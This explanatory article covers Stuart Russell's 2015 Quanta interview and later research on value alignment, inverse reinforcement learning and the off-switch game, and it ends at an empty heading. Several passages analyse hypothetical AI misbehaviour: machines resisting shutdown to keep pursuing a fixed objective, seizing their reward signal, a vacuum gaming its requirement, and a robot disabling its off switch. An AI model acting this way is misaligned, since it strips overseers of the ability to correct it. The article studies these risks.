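# Stuart Russell's 2015 Quanta interview, "Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer"

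## Background: Russell, the 2015 open letter and the problem of wrong objectives

Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* is an interview with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The journalist Natalie Wolchover talked to him in San Antonio, Texas, in March 2015, and the magazine published an edited version in April. Russell believed that a very capable machine becomes dangerous when its designers give it a slightly wrong goal, and that AI researchers should therefore aim for machines "provably aligned" with human values. He thought machines might learn those values by observing what people do.

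### Russell and the textbook

Russell got into computing partly to avoid rugby, which was compulsory at his London school. A computer science course at a nearby college excused him from it, and one of his projects there was a program that taught itself noughts and crosses. He then studied physics at Oxford, took a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and joined the Berkeley faculty. He wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, who was Google's head of research at the time of the interview.

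The first edition of Russell's AI textbook, published in 1995 according to Carnegie Council (2020) and in 1994 according to Quanta Magazine, already had a section headed "What if we do succeed?" Russell told Wolchover that people in AI had not seemed to be thinking about the question very much, probably because success was too far away. By 2015 he was suggesting that success might be "the biggest event in human history".

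### Objectives and reinforcement learning

An objective, which researchers also call a utility function or reward function, is the quantity a machine is built to maximize. The designer chooses the objective, and the machine works out which actions will raise it. This view of AI had dominated the field for about twenty years by 2015. It defines an intelligent system as one that makes good decisions, and a decision can be judged good only against an objective that someone has supplied.

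Reinforcement learning is one way to build such a system. The machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Russell's example in the interview was DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games. Its only inputs were the pixels on the screen and the score, so it started without knowing what an alien or a bullet was, or which way was left.

DQN estimates a number, Q(s, a), for each situation s on the screen and each possible move a. This number is the points the program can expect from then on if it makes that move and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later points counting somewhat less than earlier ones. After each move, the program adds the points it just won to its estimate for the best move available on the new screen, then shifts the old estimate towards that sum. Over many games the estimates improve, and the program increasingly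 chooses the move with the highest estimate.

DeepMind's researchers tried the same algorithm on 49 games. It beat all previous algorithms and reached a level comparable to a professional human games tester's. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell said. In its introduction, Quanta made the stronger claim that the algorithm played "better than humans".

DQN could hardly have had the wrong objective in an Atari game, because the aim of the game is to score points. A kitchen robot has no built-in score, so someone has to write its objective, and Russell's argument is about what happens when that person leaves something out.

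### The open letter and the grants

In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter on this subject and was the first to sign it. The letter was connected to a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. The organisers kept the press out. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists Russell as a member of the organising committee, alongside Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind, and as one of the speakers who opened the meeting with an overview. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke the next day in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction.

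The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is a mild letter. Its signatories observed that AI researchers had mostly worked on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", meaning techniques that serve whatever goal they are given. They asked for more research on making capable systems "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." An attached document suggested research directions, including ways to prove that a system meets its specification. The letter does not call for a ban or a slowdown, which may help to explain why such a wide range of people signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the leading figures in neural networks, signed. So did Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had just made the danger of advanced AI a public topic.

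Over 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Cambridge-based Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By 18 January it had more than 4,000 signatures, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*. The counter on the institute's page stood at 11,251 in September 2026.

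On 15 January, Musk pledged $10 million for research, and the institute's call for proposals drew nearly 300 applicants. On 1 July, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million. Musk was to contribute up to $6 million of this round, and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, added $1,186,000 because its staff thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The institute's later page on the programme, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. The July figure was for planned awards, which may explain the difference.

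Three of the 37 projects were about machines that learn what people prefer by observing their behaviour, the idea Russell had proposed in the interview a few months earlier. Russell's project, *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, was recommended for a grant of $342,727. Other teams studied how to explain AI decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control over weapons. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the selection but noted that deep learning, the family of methods behind DQN, was somewhat under-represented. Its staff suspected that the small budgets and long application forms had put off some strong groups.

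Wolchover interviewed Russell over breakfast in San Antonio, while the institute was still choosing among the applicants. He was in the city for less than 24 hours to address the March meeting of the American Physical Society. The society's programme, *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), lists him as the first of four speakers in a session subtitled "Existential Risk or Boon to Humanity", at 11:15 on 4 March. His talk drew a standing-room-only crowd.

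### The argument from wrong objectives

Russell had already made his case in a comment on the website Edge. In November 2014 Edge published an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on "the myth of AI" and invited comments. Russell's comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine", is about a page long.

In it, Russell conceded to the sceptics that many arguments for alarm were unconvincing, especially those based on extrapolating from the growth of computing power or on a machine spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. His own concern was machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means how well the expected outcome scores on an objective that a human designer has specified. He saw two difficulties with this.

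The objective may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. A sufficiently capable system will also tend to keep itself running and acquire physical and computational resources, whatever its objective. It needs no survival instinct to do this, because a machine built to make paperclips can't make any after someone switches it off, and it can make more with two factories than with one.

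Russell gave a mathematical reason why a small mismatch matters. Suppose that n things matter and the objective covers only k of them. A system that optimises the objective will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because they carry no weight in the calculation. If the system can gain a little of what the objective covers by giving up a lot of what it omits, it will do so, and it will keep making such trades. Russell said that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," and compared the result to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and found that this included his food.

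In the interview, Russell made the same point with an example from Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them. In a simplified version, the machine divides ten units of resources between paperclips, p, and everything else that people care about, q, so that p + q = 10. The true value of the result is √p + √q, so the first units of either are worth more than later ones, but the machine maximises only p.

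| Paperclips (p) | Everything else (q) | True value (√p + √q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the machine starts at p = 2, its work helps people at first, because there were too few paperclips. The true value peaks at an even split, returns to its starting level at p = 8 and then falls faster and faster, with the largest loss on the last unit. Somebody who checked on the machine during the first few steps would conclude that the objective was fine.

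To solve this by stopping the machine at p = 5, someone would have to notice when the peak has passed, and the machine's own measure wouldn't show it because p keeps rising. It would also have to be possible to stop the machine, and Russell's point about self-preservation applies here. At p = 5 the machine still has half of its possible paperclips to make, and it would make none of them if it were switched off.

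The loss in this example is limited, because q cannot fall below zero and so the value never drops below 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the general case and proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits something people value eventually lowers their welfare below any given level. The proof assumes that increasing one good always leaves less room for the others, that no abundance of one good can make up for an unlimited loss of another, and that the neglected good can fall far enough. The argument is weaker where the goods support each other. A paperclip factory that needed healthy workers, for example, would have a reason to leave some resources for health. Russell's word "often" therefore seems about right.

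### The sceptics of 2014 and 2015

Several prominent technologists thought the whole discussion was misguided. Lanier, in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), described the fear of superior machines as a religious story attached to a technical field. He asked readers to imagine cheap drones that fly around killing people, sent out in one case by teenagers or terrorists and in the other by a self-directed program. Since the deaths are the same in both cases, he argued that the program is a distraction and the thing to control is the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world.

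This argument works for the drones because Lanier has fixed the harm in advance. It works less well for Russell's case, in which the machine selects the means and the means are already in place. Russell pointed to a decision-maker connected through the internet to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Lanier in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* that actuators are not the reason humans rule the planet. Russell's argument does not address Lanier's second complaint, that talk of autonomous AI hides the unpaid human translators whose work the translation programs depend on.

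In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which Robohub republished, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that deep learning could recognize pictures of cats but gave a machine no intentions and no understanding of what a cat is. He thought the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by his former company iRobot, was perhaps the most purposeful robot then in existence, yet it did not know that humans exist. He also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and tended to predict it was 15 to 25 years away.

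The best-known remark of the period came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, days before Russell's talk in San Antonio, Ng said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He thought either might become a real problem in hundreds of years, but that there was nothing productive to do about it now, and he was more worried about jobs.

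Russell agreed with Brooks and Ng that malevolence was not the concern. The paperclip machine, for example, has no ill will. Their point about time is more serious, and Russell's comment on Edge opens by answering it. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction while crossing a road in London. Russell wrote that the gap between an authority calling something "impossible" and its discovery can thus be a matter of hours, rather than the centuries that Brooks had suggested.

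The story shows that an expert's confident denial is poor evidence that something is far away, but not that human-level AI was near. Russell picked a case in which the expert was wrong, and Brooks's 95 predictions include many experts who were wrong in the other direction. The gap of hours is also slightly misleading, because it is the time between Rutherford's remark and Szilard's idea. Szilard did not demonstrate neutron-induced fission of uranium until March 1939, more than five years later. Russell wrote that none of this was proof of catastrophe, but that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility would be enough.

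Russell gave a better answer to Ng further down the same page, though he was not addressing Ng. He argued that even fairly unintelligent systems will need roughly the right values to work among people, so researchers can do useful work on the problem long before human-level AI arrives. He did not want governments to regulate basic research, which he thought was neither feasible nor well aimed. He wanted researchers to treat the problem as part of AI itself, as fusion researchers treat containment as part of fusion, and to replace the goal of pure intelligence with intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Wolchover's first question in San Antonio was what that phrase meant.

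## What Russell said in the interview

### "Provably aligned"

Russell called the phrase "a deliberately provocative statement", because proofs seem incompatible with something as vague as human values. People's behaviour reveals much of what they value, and he hoped to prove that a machine could "get" most of it. Some "bits and pieces left in the corners" would remain that the machine misunderstood or people disagreed about. As long as the machine had the basics right, he said, "you should be able to show that it cannot be very harmful."

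Some readers of his Edge comment had objected to the phrase in 2014. One pointed out that people's values differ, so no machine can match everybody's. The same reader denied that people have utility functions. Another asked what utility function an addict would have who phones his dealer knowing he will feel worse the next day.

Disagreement about values is less of a problem for Russell's modest version than for the phrase itself. People who disagree about politics will usually agree that a robot should not burn the house down, and a proof of limited harm needs only the values they share. The missing utility function is a harder problem, because a proof has to be about something exact. An approximation might be enough, but Russell's own argument about omitted variables makes approximations suspect, because the less central values are exactly what an approximate objective would omit. "The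 basics" would therefore have to include everything people would mind losing altogether, which is more than the word suggests.

### Learning values from behaviour

Russell proposed that a machine would get these values through inverse reinforcement learning, in which it observes behaviour and looks for the reward that would explain it.

He had worked out the mathematics fifteen years earlier with Andrew Ng, the same Ng who had just made the remark about Mars. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell considered a world with a finite number of states and a person who always acts in the best way for some reward that the observer cannot see. Call the action this person takes in each state a1. Ng and Russell proved that a reward R explains the behaviour if and only if, for every other action a,

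(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is a list of rewards, one for each state. P_a1 is a table whose entry in row i, column j is the probability that action a1 takes the person from state i to state j. P_a is the corresponding table for action a. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by γ for each step the person waits for it. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

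The term (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state by always taking a1. Multiplying it by P_a1 − P_a shows, for each state, how much more future reward the person can expect after taking a1 than after taking a. The condition holds if no entry is negative, which means the person never gains by switching to a for one step.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently, so a zero reward is useless as an explanation. Ruling it out still leaves other rewards. For example, a kitchen might have two states, no coffee (reward r1) and coffee (reward r2), where making coffee always leads to the second and doing nothing always leads to the first. If the owner always makes coffee, the condition reduces to r2 ≥ r1. Rewards of 0 and 1 satisfy it, and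 so do 0 and 100, or −5 and −4.

The kitchen example illustrates a general problem. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that whenever some reward makes the observed behaviour strictly the best, infinitely many others do too, even if rewards that differ only in scale count as one. Ng and Russell knew of this problem. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, they suggested favouring rewards that put the observed action well ahead of the next best one, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. These rules are sensible, but they come from the observer and add no information about the person.

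Russell gave the example of a domestic robot that sees its owner get out of bed, grind "some brown round things in a very noisy machine", do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should infer that the owner values coffee in the morning.

Such an inference could use Bayes' rule. People are not perfectly consistent, so suppose that the owner chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. The effort of making coffee subtracts one unit of value, and a cup adds three units for an owner who values coffee and none for one who doesn't. An owner who values coffee is then two units better off making it than doing nothing, and makes it with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. An owner who doesn't value it is one unit worse off, and makes it with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + 1) = 0.27.

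If the robot starts with even odds, one morning of coffee-making raises the probability that the owner values coffee to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. Each further morning multiplies the odds by 0.88/0.27, about 3.3, so the probability is 91% after two mornings and 97% after three.

However, the robot might also suppose that the owner likes the noise of the grinder. If the noise is worth three units and the coffee nothing, this hypothesis also gives a probability of 0.88 every morning, so even a thousand mornings will not shift the odds between the two hypotheses. The owner's happiness afterwards doesn't distinguish them either. The difference doesn't matter if the robot only copies the routine, but a robot that acts on the wrong reward might run the empty grinder all day.

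Observing the person in different surroundings would help. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for this kind of slightly random chooser, complete knowledge of behaviour in one environment still leaves one number per state undetermined. If the observer sees choices made for the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, the reward can be determined up to an added constant, which doesn't affect choices. Observing the coffee drinker for a week in a hotel with a silent machine might be enough.

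The ambiguity also matters when the robot can't deliver the best outcome. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in all but the smallest problems, two rewards can have the same best actions but rank the other ways of behaving differently. The robot might know to make coffee when there are beans, but not know whether its owner would prefer tea or nothing when there are none.

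Russell wanted machines to learn from books, films and the web, and not just from watching people in kitchens. These sources hold an enormous amount of information about what people do and what others think of it, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why." The information about attitudes is probably more useful, because a robot may never see anybody steal, and could not tell from that alone whether people disapprove of stealing or have just never thought of it. Stories show both theft and people's disapproval of it. But they also contain far more murders than ordinary life does, so a machine would have to learn how fiction differs from a record of events.

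Wolchover asked about differences in human values, which Russell called "an intrinsic problem". He said machines could err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but that this might be difficult. He did not say why, but one reason may be that people also disagree about when it is wrong to do nothing.

Russell was more confident about commerce. A domestic robot needs a good cross-section of human values, or it will do things like put the cat in the oven because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. One or two such incidents would destroy people's confidence in the product, so he saw a huge economic incentive to get values right and expected "a values industry" to grow up around the problem. This argument seems good for harms that customers notice at once and care about, but weaker for harms that fall on strangers or appear only years after the sale.

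Russell then asked whether, if some intelligent systems behave well, more intelligent ones will too with the same values, or whether they need better and better value functions "that clean up all the loose ends", but he could not answer. The paperclip example suggests that they need better ones, since a machine too weak to get past the best mix would look perfectly well behaved. Good behaviour in one system would then be poor evidence that a more intelligent one will behave well.

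### What machines could not yet do

How soon this becomes urgent depends on what machines still lack, which Russell discussed through a puzzle from his thesis research in the 1980s. A rational agent is usually defined as one that considers every possible sequence of actions and picks the one that leads to its goal. This means optimizing "over the entire future of the universe", which no computer can do, and Russell did not think AI's aim should be something impossible.

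Russell and Subramanian (1995) had described the difficulty more exactly in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that always finds the right move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find it. They proposed judging the agent's program instead of each action, and called an agent "bounded optimal" if it behaves as well as possible given its computational resources. They showed how to construct such agents in simple settings, including an automated mail sorter. Russell was already trying to prove things about agents twenty years before the interview, though the proofs were about competence, not values.

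In practice, Russell told Wolchover, people and programs rely on tricks. One is to look a short way ahead and guess the rest. A chess program, for example, looks about a dozen moves ahead, estimates how promising the resulting positions are, and chooses a move that leads toward a good one.

The other trick is to plan in large, abstract steps. Russell said that a person performs roughly 20 trillion physical actions in a lifetime, and that coming to San Antonio to give his talk took "1.3 billion or something". The slides for one of his earlier talks, *Life* (2012), derive the first number from 100 years of 640 muscles each receiving ten commands a second. At that rate of 6,400 actions a second, 1.3 billion actions take about 56 hours. Russell was in the city for less than 24 hours, so the figure for the trip is rather high unless it includes the travel and some preparation, but it is the right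 order of magnitude.

Nobody can search that far ahead one action at a time. Milan (2024), in *Combinatorial math and the impossibility of rationality*, quotes a calculation from Russell's later book *Human Compatible*. In that calculation, a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the world's fastest spends a year listing every possible sequence of English words and gets as far as sequences of eleven words.

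People avoid this search by thinking "I'll go on Expedia and book a flight" and leaving the details until they need them. In the slides' example for machines, "Go to San Francisco airport" breaks down into walking to the train station and taking the train, and each of these breaks down further, eventually into single movements. This saves work only if the planner has a true description of what each large step can achieve. It can then establish that an abstract plan will succeed before filling in the movements. In one test, on a simulated warehouse problem with a 90-step solution, planners without such descriptions had not finished after 10,000 seconds.

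In that research, people wrote the large steps by hand. Russell told Wolchover that one of the missing pieces was where those steps would come from if people did not write them. He did not think the Atari program DQN was working out abstract actions for itself. It failed at games in which a person would think "unlock the door" and go to fetch the key.

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a game of this kind. The player earns 100 points for picking up a key and 300 for reaching a door, and nothing on the way to either. DQN scored zero, according to *Deep Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018). Until the program reaches the key by chance, it has no points to learn from. If reaching the key took 20 particular moves in a row, each chosen from eight options, random play would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The real odds are better because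 many routes lead to the key, but they were evidently still too low for DQN to score.

In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), published a year after the interview, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues split the program into two levels. The upper level chooses a goal, such as reaching a particular object, and the lower level earns an internal reward for getting there. They first tried the idea, without neural networks, on a row of six positions. The agent received a reward of 1 if it visited the far end before finishing and 0.01 if it did not. An ordinary learner ended up with 0.01, while the two-level one averaged about 0.13. But the researchers had given it the list of possible goals, which here was all six positions. They wrote that discovering useful large actions with neural networks was still an open problem, so the result supports Russell's diagnosis more than it solves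 the problem.

Russell thought solving this problem was "certainly not impossible" and would bring another big increase in capability. He added that there were "two or three problems like that", and that if researchers solved all of them, it was not clear to him that any major obstacle would remain before human-level AI. This was a cautious view, but very different from Brooks's. Russell gave no date and did not identify the other problems.

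He also described the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines become good enough at AI research to redesign their own software and hardware. He thought the argument about wrong objectives was the most convincing reason for concern. But machines redesigning themselves makes the problem of proof harder, because the program somebody checked may not be the one running a year later.

### What a proof could cover

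Wolchover asked how anyone could verify a machine's behaviour in all possible circumstances. Russell first addressed the fear that a machine might replace its own goals. He said it would be relatively easy to prove that this can't happen with DQN, a program that plays Atari games. Learning changes the program's estimates but not its instruction to maximize the score, and no move in a game can change that instruction.

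Russell also discussed "wire-heading", in which a machine takes over whatever reports its reward. A player could open the Atari console and alter the part that produces the score. DQN could not do this, because it "doesn't have a robot arm", but a machine that acts in the physical world might. Russell wanted a proof that such a machine would never tamper with its score even though it could, which he called "a more difficult proof".

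A proof that the goal stays fixed would not be enough, because a wire-heading machine has kept its goal. It still maximizes the number it was built to maximize, but in an easier way. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark raised the same worry in the Future of Life Institute's research-priorities document, which they wrote to accompany the open letter. They expected that very capable reinforcement learners would try to manipulate or seize their reward signals, and gave this as a reason to study machines that learn values instead.

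Russell found some promise in work on cyber-physical systems, which couple computers to the real world. An air traffic control program is a set of bits, but people want a theorem about aeroplanes. His solution was to describe the physical world very conservatively, by stating limits on what aeroplanes can do. The theorem then holds as long as real aeroplanes stay within those limits.

Suppose that no aircraft flies faster than 250 metres per second and that the program checks every pair of aircraft every five seconds. Each aircraft covers at most 1,250 metres between checks, so the gap between two aircraft can shrink by at most 2.5 kilometres. If the gap is larger than that at one check, they cannot collide before the next. The proof doesn't require predicting the weather or the pilots' decisions. A complete system would also need a proof that the program can always turn the aircraft away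 in time to keep the gap large enough, and it would probably keep them further apart than necessary.

The research-priorities document gives the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the aircraft, φ is the speed limit together with the gap at the last check, and ψ is that no collisions happen before the next check. The theorem does not protect the aircraft if φ is false, for instance if a fighter jet enters the area at 400 metres per second.

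It also fails people if ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container, it will meet this requirement perfectly by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, over and over. The requirement should have been a clean floor, but no proof could have revealed the mistake, since nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare the requirement with.

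This is the main gap between the aircraft and Russell's larger hope. A collision is easy to define, and engineers can measure distance. A proof that a household robot "cannot be very harmful" needs a ψ that defines harm just as exactly. If the robot learns its values by observation, the proof also needs a φ about people, that their choices reflect their values in the way the learning method assumes. The addict who phones his dealer violates that assumption. So Russell's phrase was provocative for a good reason, and the theorem is harder to state than to prove.

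Wolchover then raised Russell's own remark that formal verification of AI systems might not be mathematically possible. The reason is that, as Alan Turing proved, no program can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Nor can any program decide this for good behaviour. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give an informal argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose a perfect checker for aligned programs existed. A hostile programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if it is "misaligned". The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every property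 of what a program computes, except those that all programs or no programs have.

The result rules out a test that works on every program, but it still allows a proof about one program designed with that proof in mind. Engineers can likewise calculate the load on a bridge they have designed, even though arbitrary structures are difficult to judge. Melo and colleagues describe a simple design in which a second program checks every output of the first and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. As long as both programs always finish, every output of the combined system passes the check. Somebody still has to write the checking program, which brings back the problem of ψ.

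Russell thought the real difficulty was with programs that rewrite themselves. If a program could turn into any other program, a proof about it would have to cover all possible programs, and Turing's result would apply. But an AI system would write its successor based on its existing program and its experience, which might restrict the possibilities a good deal. Russell said "we don't have much knowledge as yet" about how much experience could affect the next design.

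One could require a machine to prove that each successor is safe before switching to it. The research-priorities document points out an obstacle from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that reasons within such a system therefore can't prove that a successor with the same rules of reasoning will prove only true things. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but repeating this would make each successor weaker than the last. The obstacle does not prevent a machine from proving something specific about a new version, for example that the part which keeps aircraft apart is unchanged. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that it was not yet clear whether or how anyone could overcome the problem.

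Wired.com reprinted the interview. The World Economic Forum published only the introduction, under the title *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert*, and linked to Quanta for the rest.

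## From the interview to Human Compatible, 2015 to 2020

When Wolchover asked about differences in human values, Russell told Quanta Magazine, "I think we will have to build in these value functions." His 2019 book *Human Compatible* warned against this. In a passage that the magazine editor Nathan Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell called putting in values "exactly the mistake I am saying we should avoid", because they are so hard to get exactly right and a wrong set could be catastrophic. He now proposed a machine that would work for people while staying unsure what they want.

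### An older idea than the interview

Wolchover told the history of this idea in January 2020, in the Quanta Magazine article *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*. In 2014, while on sabbatical in Paris, Russell was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it struck him that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". That left the question of how a machine would know what improves human experience. A few months later, he talked with Bostrom about inverse reinforcement learning at a meeting at the German foreign ministry in Berlin. He realised that a machine that doesn't know what people prefer could learn this from their behaviour.

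Russell was recalling this more than five years later, but an essay he wrote for Edge in 2015 supports his account. In it he suggested giving machines "very broad priors" about human values (starting probabilities spread over many possibilities) and making them risk-averse. Such a machine would consult people at length before doing anything serious. He also described the robot that watches its owner make coffee, adding that it "is not learning to desire coffee or tea" but learning how to be useful to someone who does.

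The published interview includes the coffee but not the broad priors or the remark. The magazine condensed the conversation, so Russell may have mentioned them over breakfast. Without them, safety seems to depend on the machine getting human values nearly right, and the interview doesn't explain what the machine should do until then.

### The assistance game

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues soon gave the idea a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game with two players, a human and a robot. The reward at each step depends on the state of the world, on what both players do, and on a quantity θ that describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each value θ might take. The players see each other's actions, and both receive the human's reward.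 If the human wants coffee, for example, the robot gains when the human gets some, but it gains nothing from having coffee itself.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 essay, Russell explained why the human can't just program θ into the robot, even though she knows it. She knows it only in the way people know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut". They can act on the difference without being able to write down the rule.

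Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human behaves as if the robot were not there. The robot learns poorly from this behavior, because someone who makes coffee efficiently will never show it where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the point with a small example. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

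A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot then infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gets 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

For any θ, starting with one of each brings her 1 + 50 = 51, and starting with two staples brings her 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples if θ is above 41/92 and, by the same reasoning, better than two paperclips if θ is below 51/92. This makes one of each the best choice when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

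The researchers also ran a simulation, using 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, in which a robot learned from a demonstrated route across a grid. In the case they illustrate, a demonstrator acting as if alone went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who chose the route to teach the robot visited both good areas. Over the whole experiment, deliberate teaching gave better results on all three measures.

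*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves another limit on a robot that assumes its human acts alone. Suppose one goal has a single best action, and a second goal has two best actions, including that one. If the robot starts out treating the goals as equally likely and sees the human take the shared action, it can be at most two-thirds sure of the first goal, even if the human never makes a mistake, because a person with the second goal would take that action half the time.

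The best solution to an assistance game requires the two players to agree beforehand on how to read each other's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that nobody can program the human to follow this agreement, so real owners will teach in ways the robot doesn't expect.

### The off switch

In 2014 Russell had argued that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason.

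In the numerical version in Wolchover's article, a robot called Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for a human called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room's value to her is between −40 and +60. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking the room is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Robbie can also tell Harriet the plan and let her either allow it or switch Robbie off.

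Harriet allows the booking if U is positive, which has a probability of 0.6. The room is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because with a probability of 0.4 she prevents a booking that would have been worth −20 to her on average.

The general result is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. The left side is the value of letting the human decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of U and as 0. If U might be positive and might be negative, asking is strictly better. The robot doesn't need to be risk-averse, as Russell had suggested on Edge. It only has to care about the average result for Harriet.

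The result holds only if the human chooses well and the robot is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler doesn't know when to press a button, so the car shouldn't give the toddler one.

If Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, which is more than 10 only if e is below 8/26, or about 31%. The next table repeats the calculation for narrower ranges with the same average.

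| Robbie's range for U | Booking without asking | Asking, if Harriet never errs | Error rate above which asking no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18.0 | 31% |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 20% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10.0 | 0% |

So the more Robbie learns about Harriet, the less reason it has to consult her. This is harmless if Robbie has learned correctly, but the off switch is there in case it hasn't. The trade-off remains in later work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the robot learns from the human's stated preferences, it also has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows that the human is irrational.

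Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too unsure to propose anything useful. The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide for itself. This restriction fits badly with the rest of Russell's programme, because he wanted machines to learn from books and films, which are other sources of this information.

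### The three principles

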